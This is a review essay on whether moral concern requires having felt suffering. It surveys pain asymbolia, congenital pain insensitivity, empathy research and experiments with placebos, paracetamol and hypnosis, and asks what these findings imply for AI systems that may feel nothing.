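# Moral concern without felt suffering: evidence from congenital pain insensitivity, psychopathy and alexithymia, and what it implies for AI

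## Feeling pain, knowing about pain and caring about it

Moral concern means treating another's suffering as a reason to do or not do something, for the other's sake. A father who gets up at night for a crying child shows it, and so does a stranger who sends money to help people in a famine she has only read about. Such concern may grow out of experience, with people who know and dread pain extending that dread to others. But it is not clear that someone must have suffered, or even be able to suffer, to take the suffering of others seriously.

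Three groups of people provide evidence about whether moral concern requires felt suffering. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, have never felt ordinary physical pain, though they have other feelings. People high in psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and lack of guilt, often feel little when others suffer. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings.

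All of these people are conscious. They have phenomenal states, meaning states that feel like something to the one who is in them, so none of these people is a direct model of an AI system that feels nothing. Researchers dispute whether present AI systems have phenomenal states, so the question about AI is conditional. If a system has information about suffering but feels no suffering itself, could it reliably represent the suffering of others and give it weight?

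### Pain that does not bother the patient

Pain has a sensory side and an affective side, and psychologists ask about them separately. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, explained this to a patient using a standard comparison with a radio. A listener can say how loud the radio is and also how unpleasant it is to hear. Loudness corresponds to the intensity of pain, and unpleasantness to how much the pain bothers the person, which is what makes pain a form of suffering.

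In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, patients seem to notice pain but not mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928, and the review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 cases since. In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) reviewed the old case reports and found patients who smiled or laughed when a doctor pricked them, and who held out another part of the body for more. One patient in the 1930s said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

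In the most careful study, from 1988, the neurologists Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda examined six patients who were alert, had no dementia and could still perceive pain. They pricked and pinched the patients, squeezed their Achilles tendons and threatened their eyes with needles. None of the patients groaned or became angry, and some were remarkably cheerful. In three of the six, the neurologists also measured the electric current at which pain began and the current at which it became intolerable. Pain began at 5.1 milliamperes on average, against 3.9 for five healthy people, which was not a significant difference. But the gap between the onset of pain and intolerable pain was more than 600% greater in the patients.

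The philosopher Nikola Grahek interpreted such cases as pain without painfulness. Griffith and Kind think this goes well beyond the evidence. Schilder and Stengel's first patient didn't say that a prick hurt until the examiner asked "Did that hurt?", and she then wondered whether it was her heart that hurt. In a later series of ten patients, two remembered the pinpricks but said they had felt no pain. Many asymbolic patients also have trouble understanding or producing speech, so their words are a poor guide to what they feel. These doubts about the testimony are fair, but they apply less to the electrical measurements, in which patients reported pain starting at roughly the same intensity as healthy people did, though three patients is a very small sample.

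Other philosophers accept that the patients feel pain but disagree about what is missing. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) argues that the brain no longer models the signal of damage as belonging to the self, so the signal never acquires emotional importance. On either account, the patient knows about her pain but is not moved by it, rather like a cold observer of a stranger's pain.

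### Several things that go by the name of empathy

People can also know that somebody else is in pain without minding it. The everyday word "empathy" makes this easy to miss because it covers at least four responses.

Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. In *The anatomy of empathy*, Lockwood (2016) adds that the observer must be aware that the other person is the source of the feeling. Without that awareness, the observer has only caught an emotion, as people in a crowd catch panic.

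Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, with or without feeling anything oneself. It is not inherently kind. The psychologist Daniel Batson points out in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that a good chess player or negotiator imagines an opponent's point of view to beat them.

Empathic concern is warmth or care directed at someone in distress, and it doesn't require feeling what they feel. In Batson's example, a passer-by can feel a great deal for an unconscious accident victim, even though the victim feels nothing.

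Personal distress is one's own discomfort at another's suffering. A widely used questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, measures it by asking people whether they "go to pieces" when they see someone who badly needs help. Personal distress can lead people to help, but it can just as well lead them to leave. The psychologist Eric Stocks, commenting on Batson's essay, reported that an unpleasant emotion caught from a victim leads to helping only when the observer has no easier way to get rid of it. In an interview for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Feeling Others’ Pain* (2013), the neuroscientist Tania Singer said that sharing patients' suffering can lead nurses and doctors to burn out and withdraw, whereas compassion brings warmth and a strong wish to help.

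Researchers disagree about how these responses depend on one another. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that concern for others builds on an automatic tendency to share their emotions. If de Waal is right, a being that cannot share others' emotions lacks the basis for concern. Batson doubts that concern requires feeling what the other person feels. He thinks it requires only seeing that someone is in need and valuing their welfare.

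One of Batson's experiments tests a related idea, that people care about others because they see themselves in them. Undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a bad injury. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but felt the least concern for her: 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson concludes that concern for strangers is an extension of parental care. The result counts against the idea that concern comes from seeing others as like oneself, but it doesn't show whether the women could have felt any concern had they never been hurt themselves, since presumably all of them had been.

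### Do people understand others' pain by re-using their own?

Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that we can never learn through our senses what a man on the rack suffers, and that only imagination can give us an idea of it. The shared-representation hypothesis is a modern account of how this imagining works. It holds that seeing or thinking about another person's pain sets off part of the brain activity that one's own pain would produce, and that people understand the other's pain through this activity.

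One experiment is a large part of why the hypothesis is taken seriously. Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, put women in a brain scanner while their partners sat beside it. On some trials the woman received a painful stimulus, and on others she saw a signal that her partner was receiving one. Both activated the anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. Regions that process the sensory side of pain, such as the sensorimotor cortex, responded specifically to the woman's own pain. Activity in the two shared regions was also stronger in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the affective part of the pain network but not the sensory part.

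There are good reasons to doubt that people understand others' pain only by drawing on their own experience of it, which would leave a person who had never felt pain unable to understand it in others. A brain region can be active both when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain, yet do different work in each case. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* explains that critics suspect this overlap reflects general arousal or negative feeling and has little to do with pain itself.

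Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) made the strongest case for this objection in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. They compared fine-grained patterns of brain activity in 28 people who received painful heat at three levels and, in another session, looked at photographs of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries as their own. A pattern that earlier researchers had built to track physical pain distinguished high from low heat in every participant, but did no better than chance at distinguishing the worse injuries in the photographs from the milder ones. The team then built a second pattern from the responses to the photographs. It distinguished high from low observed pain in every participant, but not high from low heat. It also relied on different brain regions, several of which people use when they think about others' thoughts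 and intentions.

Later work complicates this apparent refutation. In *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, Li, Racey and colleagues (2024) tested the physical-pain pattern on three other sets of brain scans. In two of them, the pattern distinguished responses to pictures of painful scenes from responses to harmless ones. It worked best in the roughly one-quarter of people who say they feel pain themselves when they watch someone get hurt. Li and colleagues consider it unresolved whether feeling pain and seeing others in pain share circuits, and the answer may differ from person to person.

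Activity in the two regions that Singer and colleagues found, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, is weak evidence that an observer is sharing anybody's suffering. Roger, the patient to whom Feinstein and colleagues explained the radio comparison, had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala to a viral infection. He still suffered with his hand in ice water, if anything more than other people. He pulled it out after 87 seconds on average, while healthy men lasted 185. Krishnan and colleagues add that the insula and cingulate become active in many kinds of tasks that involve no pain.

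Brain scans show only which activity accompanies which experience. To test for causes, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. They expected it to increase both the participants' own pain and their empathy for a confederate who seemed to be receiving shocks. Instead, participants rated their own pain lower and found watching the other person less unpleasant. Their estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not change significantly, though in so small a group a slight drop could have gone undetected. The result contradicts the prediction, so it needs to be replicated. Still, the participants' own pain and their discomfort at another's fell together, which fits a modest version of the hypothesis, in which the two share some of the processes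 that make them unpleasant. The result gives much less support to the idea that people need their own pain to judge how much someone else is hurting.

### Judging, being moved, and the trouble with dilemmas

Knowing that someone is in pain does not determine what a person will do. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right or wrong, and moral motivation is whatever moves a person to act on that verdict. Many people, for example, judge that they ought to give blood but never do.

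Batson's experiments on motivation support the view that empathic concern makes people wish for another's good, and not only to feel better themselves. In a similar study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, some participants learned that their help might do harm in the long run. Among these participants, those whom the experimenters had led to feel concern helped less than the others, which is hard to explain if they wanted only to feel good about having helped. The philosopher Alison Denham notes that Batson's findings have met many challenges but that researchers widely regard them as supporting this view. Batson also allows for a motive he calls principlism, the wish to uphold a principle such as justice. This motive matters for an agent without feelings, because a principle might require it to relieve suffering whether or not it felt any warmth. In humans, though, loyalty to a principle may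 itself draw on feeling.

Much of the research on moral judgement uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which participants decide whether to harm one person to save several. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists call the answer "push" utilitarian, after the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. They apply this label whatever the person's reason for giving the answer. One person may say "push" because she finds the five deaths even worse than the horror of killing the man, while another may say it because killing a man does not trouble him and pushing saves more lives.

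The answer doesn't distinguish these two people because it depends only on how they weigh the lives relative to each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the first person gives each life a weight of 1 and the second gives each life a weight of 0.01. With five lives against one, she compares 5 with 1 and he compares 0.05 with 0.01. The ratio is the same, so they give the same answer. The difference would show if they had to give something up to save the workers, which a dilemma on paper doesn't require.

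### Four steps from suffering to help

Responding to another's suffering can be divided into four steps: detecting the suffering, estimating how great it is, weighing it against other things, and acting. Cognitive empathy contributes mainly to the first two. Empathic concern, or a principle that stands in for it, gives the suffering weight in the third. Personal distress can interfere with the last by making it unpleasant to stay and help.

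Two patients are in a waiting room. Patient A is in pain of 6 on a ten-point scale and shows it. Patient B is in pain of 8 and hides it. One observer cares fully about both but halves any pain that people hide, so she sees B's pain as 4 and treats A first. She gets the order wrong because she misjudges B's pain, not because she cares too little. A second observer judges both patients' pain correctly but gives other people's pain a weight of only 0.1, so A's pain counts for 0.6 and B's for 0.8. The effort of helping either patient counts for 1, so he helps neither.

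The chain and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Real minds may not take the steps in order or multiply anything. But the example shows why it is hard to tell from conduct alone where a failure lies. Neither observer goes to B first, yet if asked how much pain B is in, the first would say 4 and the second would say 8. Better training in reading faces would correct the first observer's mistake but wouldn't help the second.

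## People who have never felt pain

If people understand others' pain by drawing on their own experience of pain, anyone who has never felt pain should be poor at judging it. Researchers can test this in people with congenital insensitivity to pain, but the condition is very rare. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, an entry in an online reference work on genetic disease, estimates that it affects about one person in a million and reports fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom.

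### How the condition arises

The pain of a cut or a burn starts in nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage and send signals towards the brain. In every known genetic form of congenital pain insensitivity, these cells either don't work or fail to develop.

Faults in a gene called SCN9A cause one of the two common forms. Nociceptors use this gene to make a sodium channel, a pore that lets electrically charged sodium into the cell so that the cell can fire. The geneticist Geoffrey Woods (2012), in *Congenital Insensitivity/Indifference to Pain*, compares the channel to an amplifier, without which a pain nerve cannot fire. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) identified three mutations that disable the channel. When the researchers made laboratory cells produce the mutant versions, they measured no current above the background level. A child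 has this form only if both copies of the gene are faulty. People with this form cannot smell, but their sense of touch is intact, and Woods describes them as otherwise healthy and of normal intelligence.

Mutations in the gene NTRK1 cause the other common form, and they act earlier. *NGF-dependent neurons and neurobiology of emotions and feelings* (Indo, 2018) explains that young nerve cells compete for a limited supply of nerve growth factor, a protein that keeps them alive. NTRK1 encodes the receptor that detects it. Without a working receptor, the cells that should have become nociceptors die during development. The nerves that control sweating and prepare the body for fight or flight die too, which leaves these patients prone to dangerous fevers in hot weather.

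People with the NTRK1 form are poor test cases for a theory of empathy. Most have some intellectual disability, and GeneReviews' *NTRK1 Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* also describes moderate to severe emotional disturbance. If one of them misjudged a stranger's pain, nobody could tell whether the lack of pain was the cause. In an earlier review, *Nerve growth factor, interoception, and sympathetic neuron*, Indo points out that the missing nerves also carry information about the body's internal state, and suggests that this information underlies "gut feelings". Losing it might explain the emotional disturbance, but Indo thinks these patients probably also lack some brain cells, which could explain it just as easily.

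### What it does to a life, and which feelings remain

Babies with congenital pain insensitivity often bite off their fingertips or the tip of their tongue once they have teeth. Older children and adults burn themselves and break bones without noticing, and nearly all end up with badly damaged joints. The injuries look so much like the results of violence that a significant number of parents are suspected of abuse. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a Pakistani boy who entertained people by sticking knives in his arms and leaping out of trees, and who died jumping off a roof. Early deaths like his are one reason researchers regard pain as essential to survival, according to *Congenital insensitivity to pain* (Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin, 2003).

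Congenital insensitivity differs from pain asymbolia. Asymbolic patients presumably felt pain normally before their brain damage, so they may remember what it was like. In congenital insensitivity, no pain signal is produced, so both the sensation and the unpleasantness are missing from birth. Nagasako and colleagues reserve the term "congenital indifference to pain" for people who perceive painful stimuli from birth but are not bothered by them, and found very few convincing cases.

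People with congenital pain insensitivity still have other feelings. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005) reproduces much of one patient's case report by her doctors. She was a 32-year-old shop assistant who had given birth twice without anaesthetic or pain. As a child she had burnt her buttocks by sitting on a radiator and her scalp in a hot shower. She was ticklish, and she remembered nettles making her itch. Her only experience of physical pain was a headache that began three weeks after her younger brother died in a car crash. It felt like an enormous weight on top of her head and hurt so much that she could not concentrate at work. Aspirin and paracetamol did not help, and the pain went away by itself within about two weeks.

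Her grief was plainly real, but the doctors considered whether she had later reinterpreted it as pain. They thought this unlikely because her general practitioner had recorded the headache at the time.

There is less evidence about fear and shame. The same woman's general practitioner attributed her headache to anxiety over the death, and GeneReviews says people with the condition probably cry emotional tears. The case report also mentions that patients may adopt other people's words for pain to avoid seeming "strange" or "abnormal". Patients who do this care what others think, which is close to embarrassment but is not a measurement of shame. In the NTRK1 form, fear may cause weaker bodily reactions because the nerves for fight or flight are missing.

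The headache also shows that "never felt pain" isn't always literally true. Other case reports describe a man of 76 who recalled one severe headache from 50 years before, and a man of 38 who regularly had headaches lasting a day. Members of the one family known to have a mutation in the gene ZFHX2 feel headaches, lower back pain and labour pains. Such people have never felt the pain of a burn or a broken arm, but some have felt other kinds of pain. An occasional headache might help a person imagine the pain of somebody else's broken arm.

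### Descriptions, faces and falls

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) was the first study of how people with congenital pain insensitivity perceive pain in others. It compared 12 patients with a large group of controls. The researchers first confirmed that the patients were insensitive to pain. None of the 12 winced, pulled away or reported discomfort in response to long pinpricks, hard pressure, pinching, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius on the limbs and face.

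In the first task, participants read short descriptions of events and rated from 1 to 10 how painful each would be, for themselves and for another person. *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blogger's detailed account of the study, gives two of the events: having a tooth drilled without a painkiller and getting a mosquito bite. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the controls'. In the second task, participants saw faces showing various degrees of pain, and the patients recognized pain about as readily as the controls did.

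The third task used video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back, a boxer badly spraining an ankle and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips did not show the victims' faces or include any cries of pain. The patients' ratings were significantly lower than the controls' and varied more. The patients also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

Each task gives participants different information. A description names the event, and people who have never felt pain can still learn from others that a dentist's drill hurts. A face shows how the victim is reacting. The clips show an event, such as a back hitting the ground, and the viewer has to infer the pain. The patients therefore seem to have difficulty estimating pain when nobody displays it, much like the observer in the waiting room who halves any pain that people hide.

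A general habit of giving low numbers doesn't explain the patients' low ratings of the clips. People who have never been in pain must learn from others what a 7 means, which could have led the patients to rate everything low, but their ratings of the described events were not lowered. The choice of items is a more serious worry, because everybody has heard people discuss drilled teeth and mosquito bites, but few have been told how much it hurts to fall off a treadmill. A useful test would be to have the same patients rate a written description of each clip as well as the clip itself. If they rated the description normally and the clip too low, they would know how much the injury hurts but fail to bring it to mind when watching.

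Danziger, Prkachin and Willer also gave both groups the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, a questionnaire about how strongly people tend to share others' feelings. The two groups had similar scores. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, a strong relationship that was absent among the controls.

A natural explanation for this result is that people who have felt pain rely less on empathy to judge it in others. They know from their own falls that landing on your back hurts. A patient has no such memory and must make an effort to imagine what the victim is going through, and patients who are easily moved by others are more likely to make that effort.

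The result may also have a statistical explanation. The patients' ratings of the clips varied more than the controls' ratings. A questionnaire cannot predict differences in ratings well when people hardly differ, so the controls' agreement may partly explain why no relationship appeared among them. Twelve people are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If a study of 12 people found a correlation of 0.7, for example, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9.

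The researchers contrasted their results with Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, whose hero is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. They concluded that empathy for pain does not necessarily require normal experience of it, but that a person without such experience may greatly underestimate others' pain, especially without emotional cues, unless that person has enough empathy to compensate.

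### The brain scans

Danziger then used brain scans to study the question with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron. Their 2009 paper, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?*, compared 13 patients with 13 healthy people. According to *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, participants saw body parts in painful situations in one experiment and faces in pain in the other. In both, they had to imagine how the person felt. The researchers expected the patients to show less activity than normal in the anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which supposedly echo others' pain automatically. They expected the patients to rely instead on midline brain regions that people use when they take someone else's emotional point of view.

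The first prediction failed, because both regions responded normally in people who had felt hardly any pain themselves. Danziger and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that such activity comes from the observer's own pain circuits. They suggested that it reflects how emotionally significant and unpleasant the sight is, as Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*.

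Activity in the midline regions roughly matched the prediction. When patients looked at injured body parts, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead. When they looked at faces in pain, those with higher scores had more activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. The controls showed no such pattern. The 2006 study also found that empathy scores mattered only among the patients.

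However, visual areas of the patients' brains responded less than those of the controls, which Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009), a reprint of the journal's press release, attributes to weaker emotional arousal. In the controls, activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex rose with bodily arousal, but in the patients the two were unrelated. Jarrett takes this to mean that the controls simulated the injuries in a more bodily way. So two people may have similar activity in these regions while only one of them has a bodily response to what he sees.

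*The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) gives a further reason for caution. The "pain matrix" is a set of brain regions, including the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and thalamus, that reliably respond when something hurts. Many researchers had treated activity there as a sign of pain. Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who could not feel pain because of SCN9A mutations, and four controls of similar age. They pressed a 0.2-millimetre-wide tip against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each time, with a force equal to the weight of about 47 grams.

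The two patients rated the intensity of the pressing at 4.6 out of 10 on average, against 4.4 for the controls. All the controls found it painful, with an average pain rating of 3.2, while the patients felt no pain. Yet both patients had normal activity in the pain matrix, and there was no significant difference between the groups in any of its main regions. The researchers think the pain matrix responds to any striking sensation, painful or not.

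Two patients are too few to show that their brain activity was as strong as other people's, since with groups this small only a very large difference would have been significant. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison, because if a region is clearly active in even one person who feels no pain, its activity doesn't prove that pain is present.

This supports Danziger's claim that the insula and mid-cingulate cortex are not replaying the observer's own pain, but it also makes the patients' normal responses harder to interpret. They may have grasped the emotional significance of the pictures, or they may have responded just because a picture of a crushed finger is striking. Gerrans counts these patients among the most dramatic evidence that activity in the anterior insula produces distress, but the scans don't show that much. The patients may well have been distressed, but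 their reports in 2006 indicate that they were less distressed than other people. The better evidence that patients respond to others' suffering comes from what they said about faces and about events described to them.

### Do other feelings fill the gap?

*Is resonance the cement of society?*, a post on the Cognition and Culture blog, took the 2009 study as a challenge to the idea that people understand one another by resonating with one another's feelings, and asked whether they rely instead on more abstract thinking. A third possibility that fits the patients better is that they work out what a victim feels by thinking, but draw on feelings other than pain to do it. Jarrett similarly suggests that, since grief and social exclusion also activate the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, the patients may have used their experience of these to understand physical pain.

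The 2006 results give this idea some support. The patients knew as much as the controls about which events are painful, at least when they read about them. If that knowledge were enough, they should also have rated the clips normally. Instead, the patients who said on a questionnaire that they were most moved by others came closest to fully acknowledging the victims' pain.

None of this shows that the patients drew on their own grief, or any other feeling, when they judged a fall. Empathic people may instead just pay closer attention. A patient who cares about the skateboarder may watch how he lands, think about what must have happened to his spine, and rate his pain higher by inference alone. In that case feeling would motivate the patient to think hard, and something else could in principle do the same. Danziger and colleagues did not compare the patients' empathy scores with a measure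 of how well they reason about other minds, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The activity in midline regions doesn't settle the question either, because people use those regions for several kinds of thinking about others. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that patients compensate by more cognitive means, which in turn act on the insula and cingulate cortex.

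People seem able to recognise a pain in others without having felt it themselves, and those who haven't felt it probably draw on their other feelings. It is much less certain that they draw on other feelings than that they can recognise the pain. If they do, the patients with low empathy scores are especially informative, because they had neither memories of pain nor much empathy to draw on, and they tended to give the lowest ratings. Even these patients are a poor model for an AI system that feels nothing, because they can itch, worry and mourn.

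Having felt pain also does not guarantee that a person will take it seriously in others. In *Empathie et douleur*, Danziger (2013) writes that modern medicine long treated pain only as a clue to its cause and gave low priority to measuring or relieving it, though doctors had presumably felt pain themselves. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l'on a jamais éprouvée ?* adds that medical staff consistently underestimate patients' pain, and do so more when it is worse or has no known cause. Danziger thinks everyone is more or less congenitally insensitive to the pain of others, particularly when there is no pained expression or visible injury. The patients' trouble with the video clips may be an extreme case of this common failing.

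It is less clear whether people with the condition care about others' pain as much as other people do. They describe themselves as equally empathic, but a questionnaire about sharing feelings does not measure empathic concern or how much someone would give up to help. Neither of Danziger's studies asked participants whether an act was wrong or gave them a chance to help anyone. The results therefore concern the first two of the four steps from suffering to help, detecting the suffering and estimating how great it is, and provide little evidence about how much weight patients give it. They do make it doubtful that a lack of pain is enough to make a person callous, which matters because some researchers link psychopathy with reduced sensitivity to pain.

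It is also difficult to draw general lessons from these patients because they have had their whole lives to find other ways of understanding pain, and their brains may have developed differently as a result. Someone who lost the ability to feel pain later in life might understand it less well than they do, or better, because they could rely on memories. Experiments that dull ordinary people's pain for an hour avoid the problem of lifelong adaptation, but their participants all already know what it is like to be hurt.

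## Ordinary people whose pain is dulled or prolonged

People born without pain can learn to compensate for its absence, but somebody who has just taken a painkiller has had no time to do so. If people respond to others' pain partly through the system that produces their own, dulling that system should therefore dull the response at once. Researchers test this by reducing people's pain and observing what else changes.

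### A painkiller with nothing in it

Placebo analgesia is the pain relief people get from an inert treatment they believe in. It seems to work partly by releasing the body's own opioids. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, used it to reduce pain in 49 students and compared them with 53 others.

A doctor gave each student in the placebo group a pill and described it as an expensive, highly effective painkiller. Fifteen minutes later, the researchers gave the students electric shocks that were much weaker than the students believed, to make the pill seem to work. In the scanner, students in both groups sometimes received painful shocks and sometimes saw signals that a woman they had just met was receiving them. She was working with the researchers and never got a shock. The students knew she had taken no painkiller, so they had no reason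 to think her shocks hurt less.

The placebo group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group did (a standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary). They also rated the woman's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower and found it 0.44 standard deviations less unpleasant to watch. A difference of 0.52 is moderate. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had taken the pill would give the lower rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Activity in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex was also lower in the placebo group, both when they received shocks and when the woman seemed to.

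A second experiment makes it less likely that the students gave lower ratings only because they thought they ought to. All 50 participants went through the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had taken it. Those on naltrexone rated their own pain 0.62 standard deviations higher than the others did, the other person's pain 0.70 higher, and the unpleasantness of watching her pain 0.63 higher. Their ratings were close to those of the control group in the first experiment, so naltrexone had apparently undone the placebo's effects. Both halves had the same reasons to expect relief, so expectation alone can't explain the difference.

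The results still have weak points. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded ten people because the pill had not reduced their pain. This makes sense for studying what happens when pain falls, but people who respond to placebos may also be more suggestible, and the researchers did not remove less suggestible people from the control group. Naltrexone may also affect empathy without first changing a person's own pain. Braunstein and colleagues found that their participants felt less pain on naltrexone alone. They explain that the drug fairly reliably cancels pain relief triggered by something else but has inconsistent effects on its own.

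Braunstein and colleagues, who work in the same Vienna laboratory, acknowledge that the placebo studies all come from there and have yet to be independently replicated. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, from another laboratory, found reduced activity in the posterior insula rather than the anterior insula, where the Vienna researchers had found it, so this is at best a partial replication.

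### Paracetamol and hypnosis

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) relieves pain without relying on deception. In 2016, a team at Ohio State University reported two experiments with 194 students in total. The students drank either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo, waited an hour, and read stories about people who had, for example, cut a finger or lost their father. Across both experiments, paracetamol reduced the students' distress at others' pain by 0.47 standard deviations and their empathic concern by 0.45. It reduced their estimates of how much others were hurting by only 0.23, and in the second experiment their estimates for the people in the stories did not fall.

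The fall in empathic concern suggests that the drug did more than make the students more comfortable. It is less clear that their own reduced pain caused the fall. In the second experiment, the students also heard blasts of noise, which those on paracetamol rated less unpleasant, at 5.86 out of 10 on average against 6.48 for the rest. This difference statistically accounted for their weaker empathy for another student who was supposedly hearing the same noise, but not for their weaker response to the stories or to a student whom others left out of a ball game.

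Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, analysed how the 114 students in the same team's second experiment had responded to happy stories, such as one in which a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal. Paracetamol reduced the pleasure they took in other people's good fortune but did not change their general mood. Taking the drug explained about 10% of the variation in shared pleasure, compared with 8% of the variation in distress at stories of physical pain, so it probably doesn't act on pain alone. Because the analysis used the same students, it was not an independent replication. About 62% of them had correctly guessed which drink they were given, though accounting for their guesses made little difference to the results.

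Hypnosis can reduce pain without drugs. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz and colleagues scanned 20 people both in a normal state and after an anaesthetist had used hypnosis to numb their right hand. They later excluded three people. Under hypnosis, heat had to be about 1.3 degrees Celsius higher to cause the participants pain. The participants also looked at photographs of hands in surgical settings, some in painful situations, and pressed a button whenever they saw a left hand.

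In the normal state, the painful photographs produced more activity than the painless ones in the anterior insula, amygdala and thalamus, among other regions. Under hypnosis, this difference was no longer significant anywhere in the pain matrix, and a direct comparison of the two states confirmed the drop in several regions. The researchers treat the change as a loss of empathy, but they didn't ask the participants how much the hands seemed to hurt or whether they felt sorry for anyone. Hypnosis also strengthened the connection between the amygdala and a frontal region involved in self-control, so the participants may still have been able to react emotionally but held the reaction back.

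### Is the shared part specific to pain?

The overlap between felt and observed pain might come from a process specific to pain, or from a general reaction to anything unpleasant or attention-grabbing. A general reaction would help explain how people who have never felt pain can still respond to it in others.

Krishnan and colleagues found that different patterns of brain activity track felt and observed pain, which is strong evidence against a pain-specific overlap. Braboszcz and colleagues reply that Krishnan's team told participants to imagine the injuries as their own, which encouraged deliberate perspective-taking. Their own participants only had to spot left hands, so any response to the pain was more automatic, and a pattern analysis showed that felt and observed pain overlapped in the insula. The difference in instructions may well matter, but it is odd that imagining an injury to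 your own hand would hide the similarity, since it should, if anything, make the brain's response look more like its response to real pain.

Braboszcz and colleagues also tested whether hypnosis had dulled responses to anything striking. They occasionally showed pictures of other body parts, which stood out because they were rare. The insula and cingulate cortex responded to these at least as strongly under hypnosis as in the normal state. This counts against the idea that hypnosis reduced attention. It doesn't rule out that hypnosis dulled responses to anything unpleasant, because the rare pictures had no emotional content.

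In a later experiment from the Vienna laboratory, the placebo painkiller also made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, both when participants felt it themselves and when they empathised with somebody else who did. But an opioid blocker reversed only the effect on pain, and the placebo reduced activity in the mid-cingulate cortex only for pain. The overlap between feeling pain and empathising with it therefore seems to include both a general reaction to unpleasant things and something more particular to pain that involves opioids.

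The evidence that people replay the bodily details of someone else's injury is weaker. Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, review many experiments in which pictures of injured bodies activated brain regions for touch and movement. They interpret this activity mainly as part of a system for defending one's own body. For example, the reflex that pulls a limb away from something painful grows stronger when people see others in pain, but also when they see unpleasant pictures that show no pain. In Hartmann, Riva and colleagues' *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), a placebo treatment aimed at one hand did not specifically reduce empathy for pain in that hand, which it should have done if observers were copying the sensation in the injured part.

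### Working to spare someone a shock

A person can rate someone's pain lower and still be just as willing to help. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, therefore measured help that took effort. They gave 45 people a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 who had none. Each participant chose 75 times between resting while another person received six shocks and squeezing a handgrip, at 30% to 70% of their full strength, to spare that person one to five of the shocks. As in the earlier experiments, the other person was an actor who received no shocks.

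The placebo group chose to help less often when they could spare the other person only one shock, but the groups did not differ significantly when they could spare two or more. After choosing to help, the placebo group squeezed with about 2% less force. The groups did not differ significantly when they squeezed to win money for themselves. This suggests that the pill had not made people less willing to make an effort in general, though the researchers tested this only once per person.

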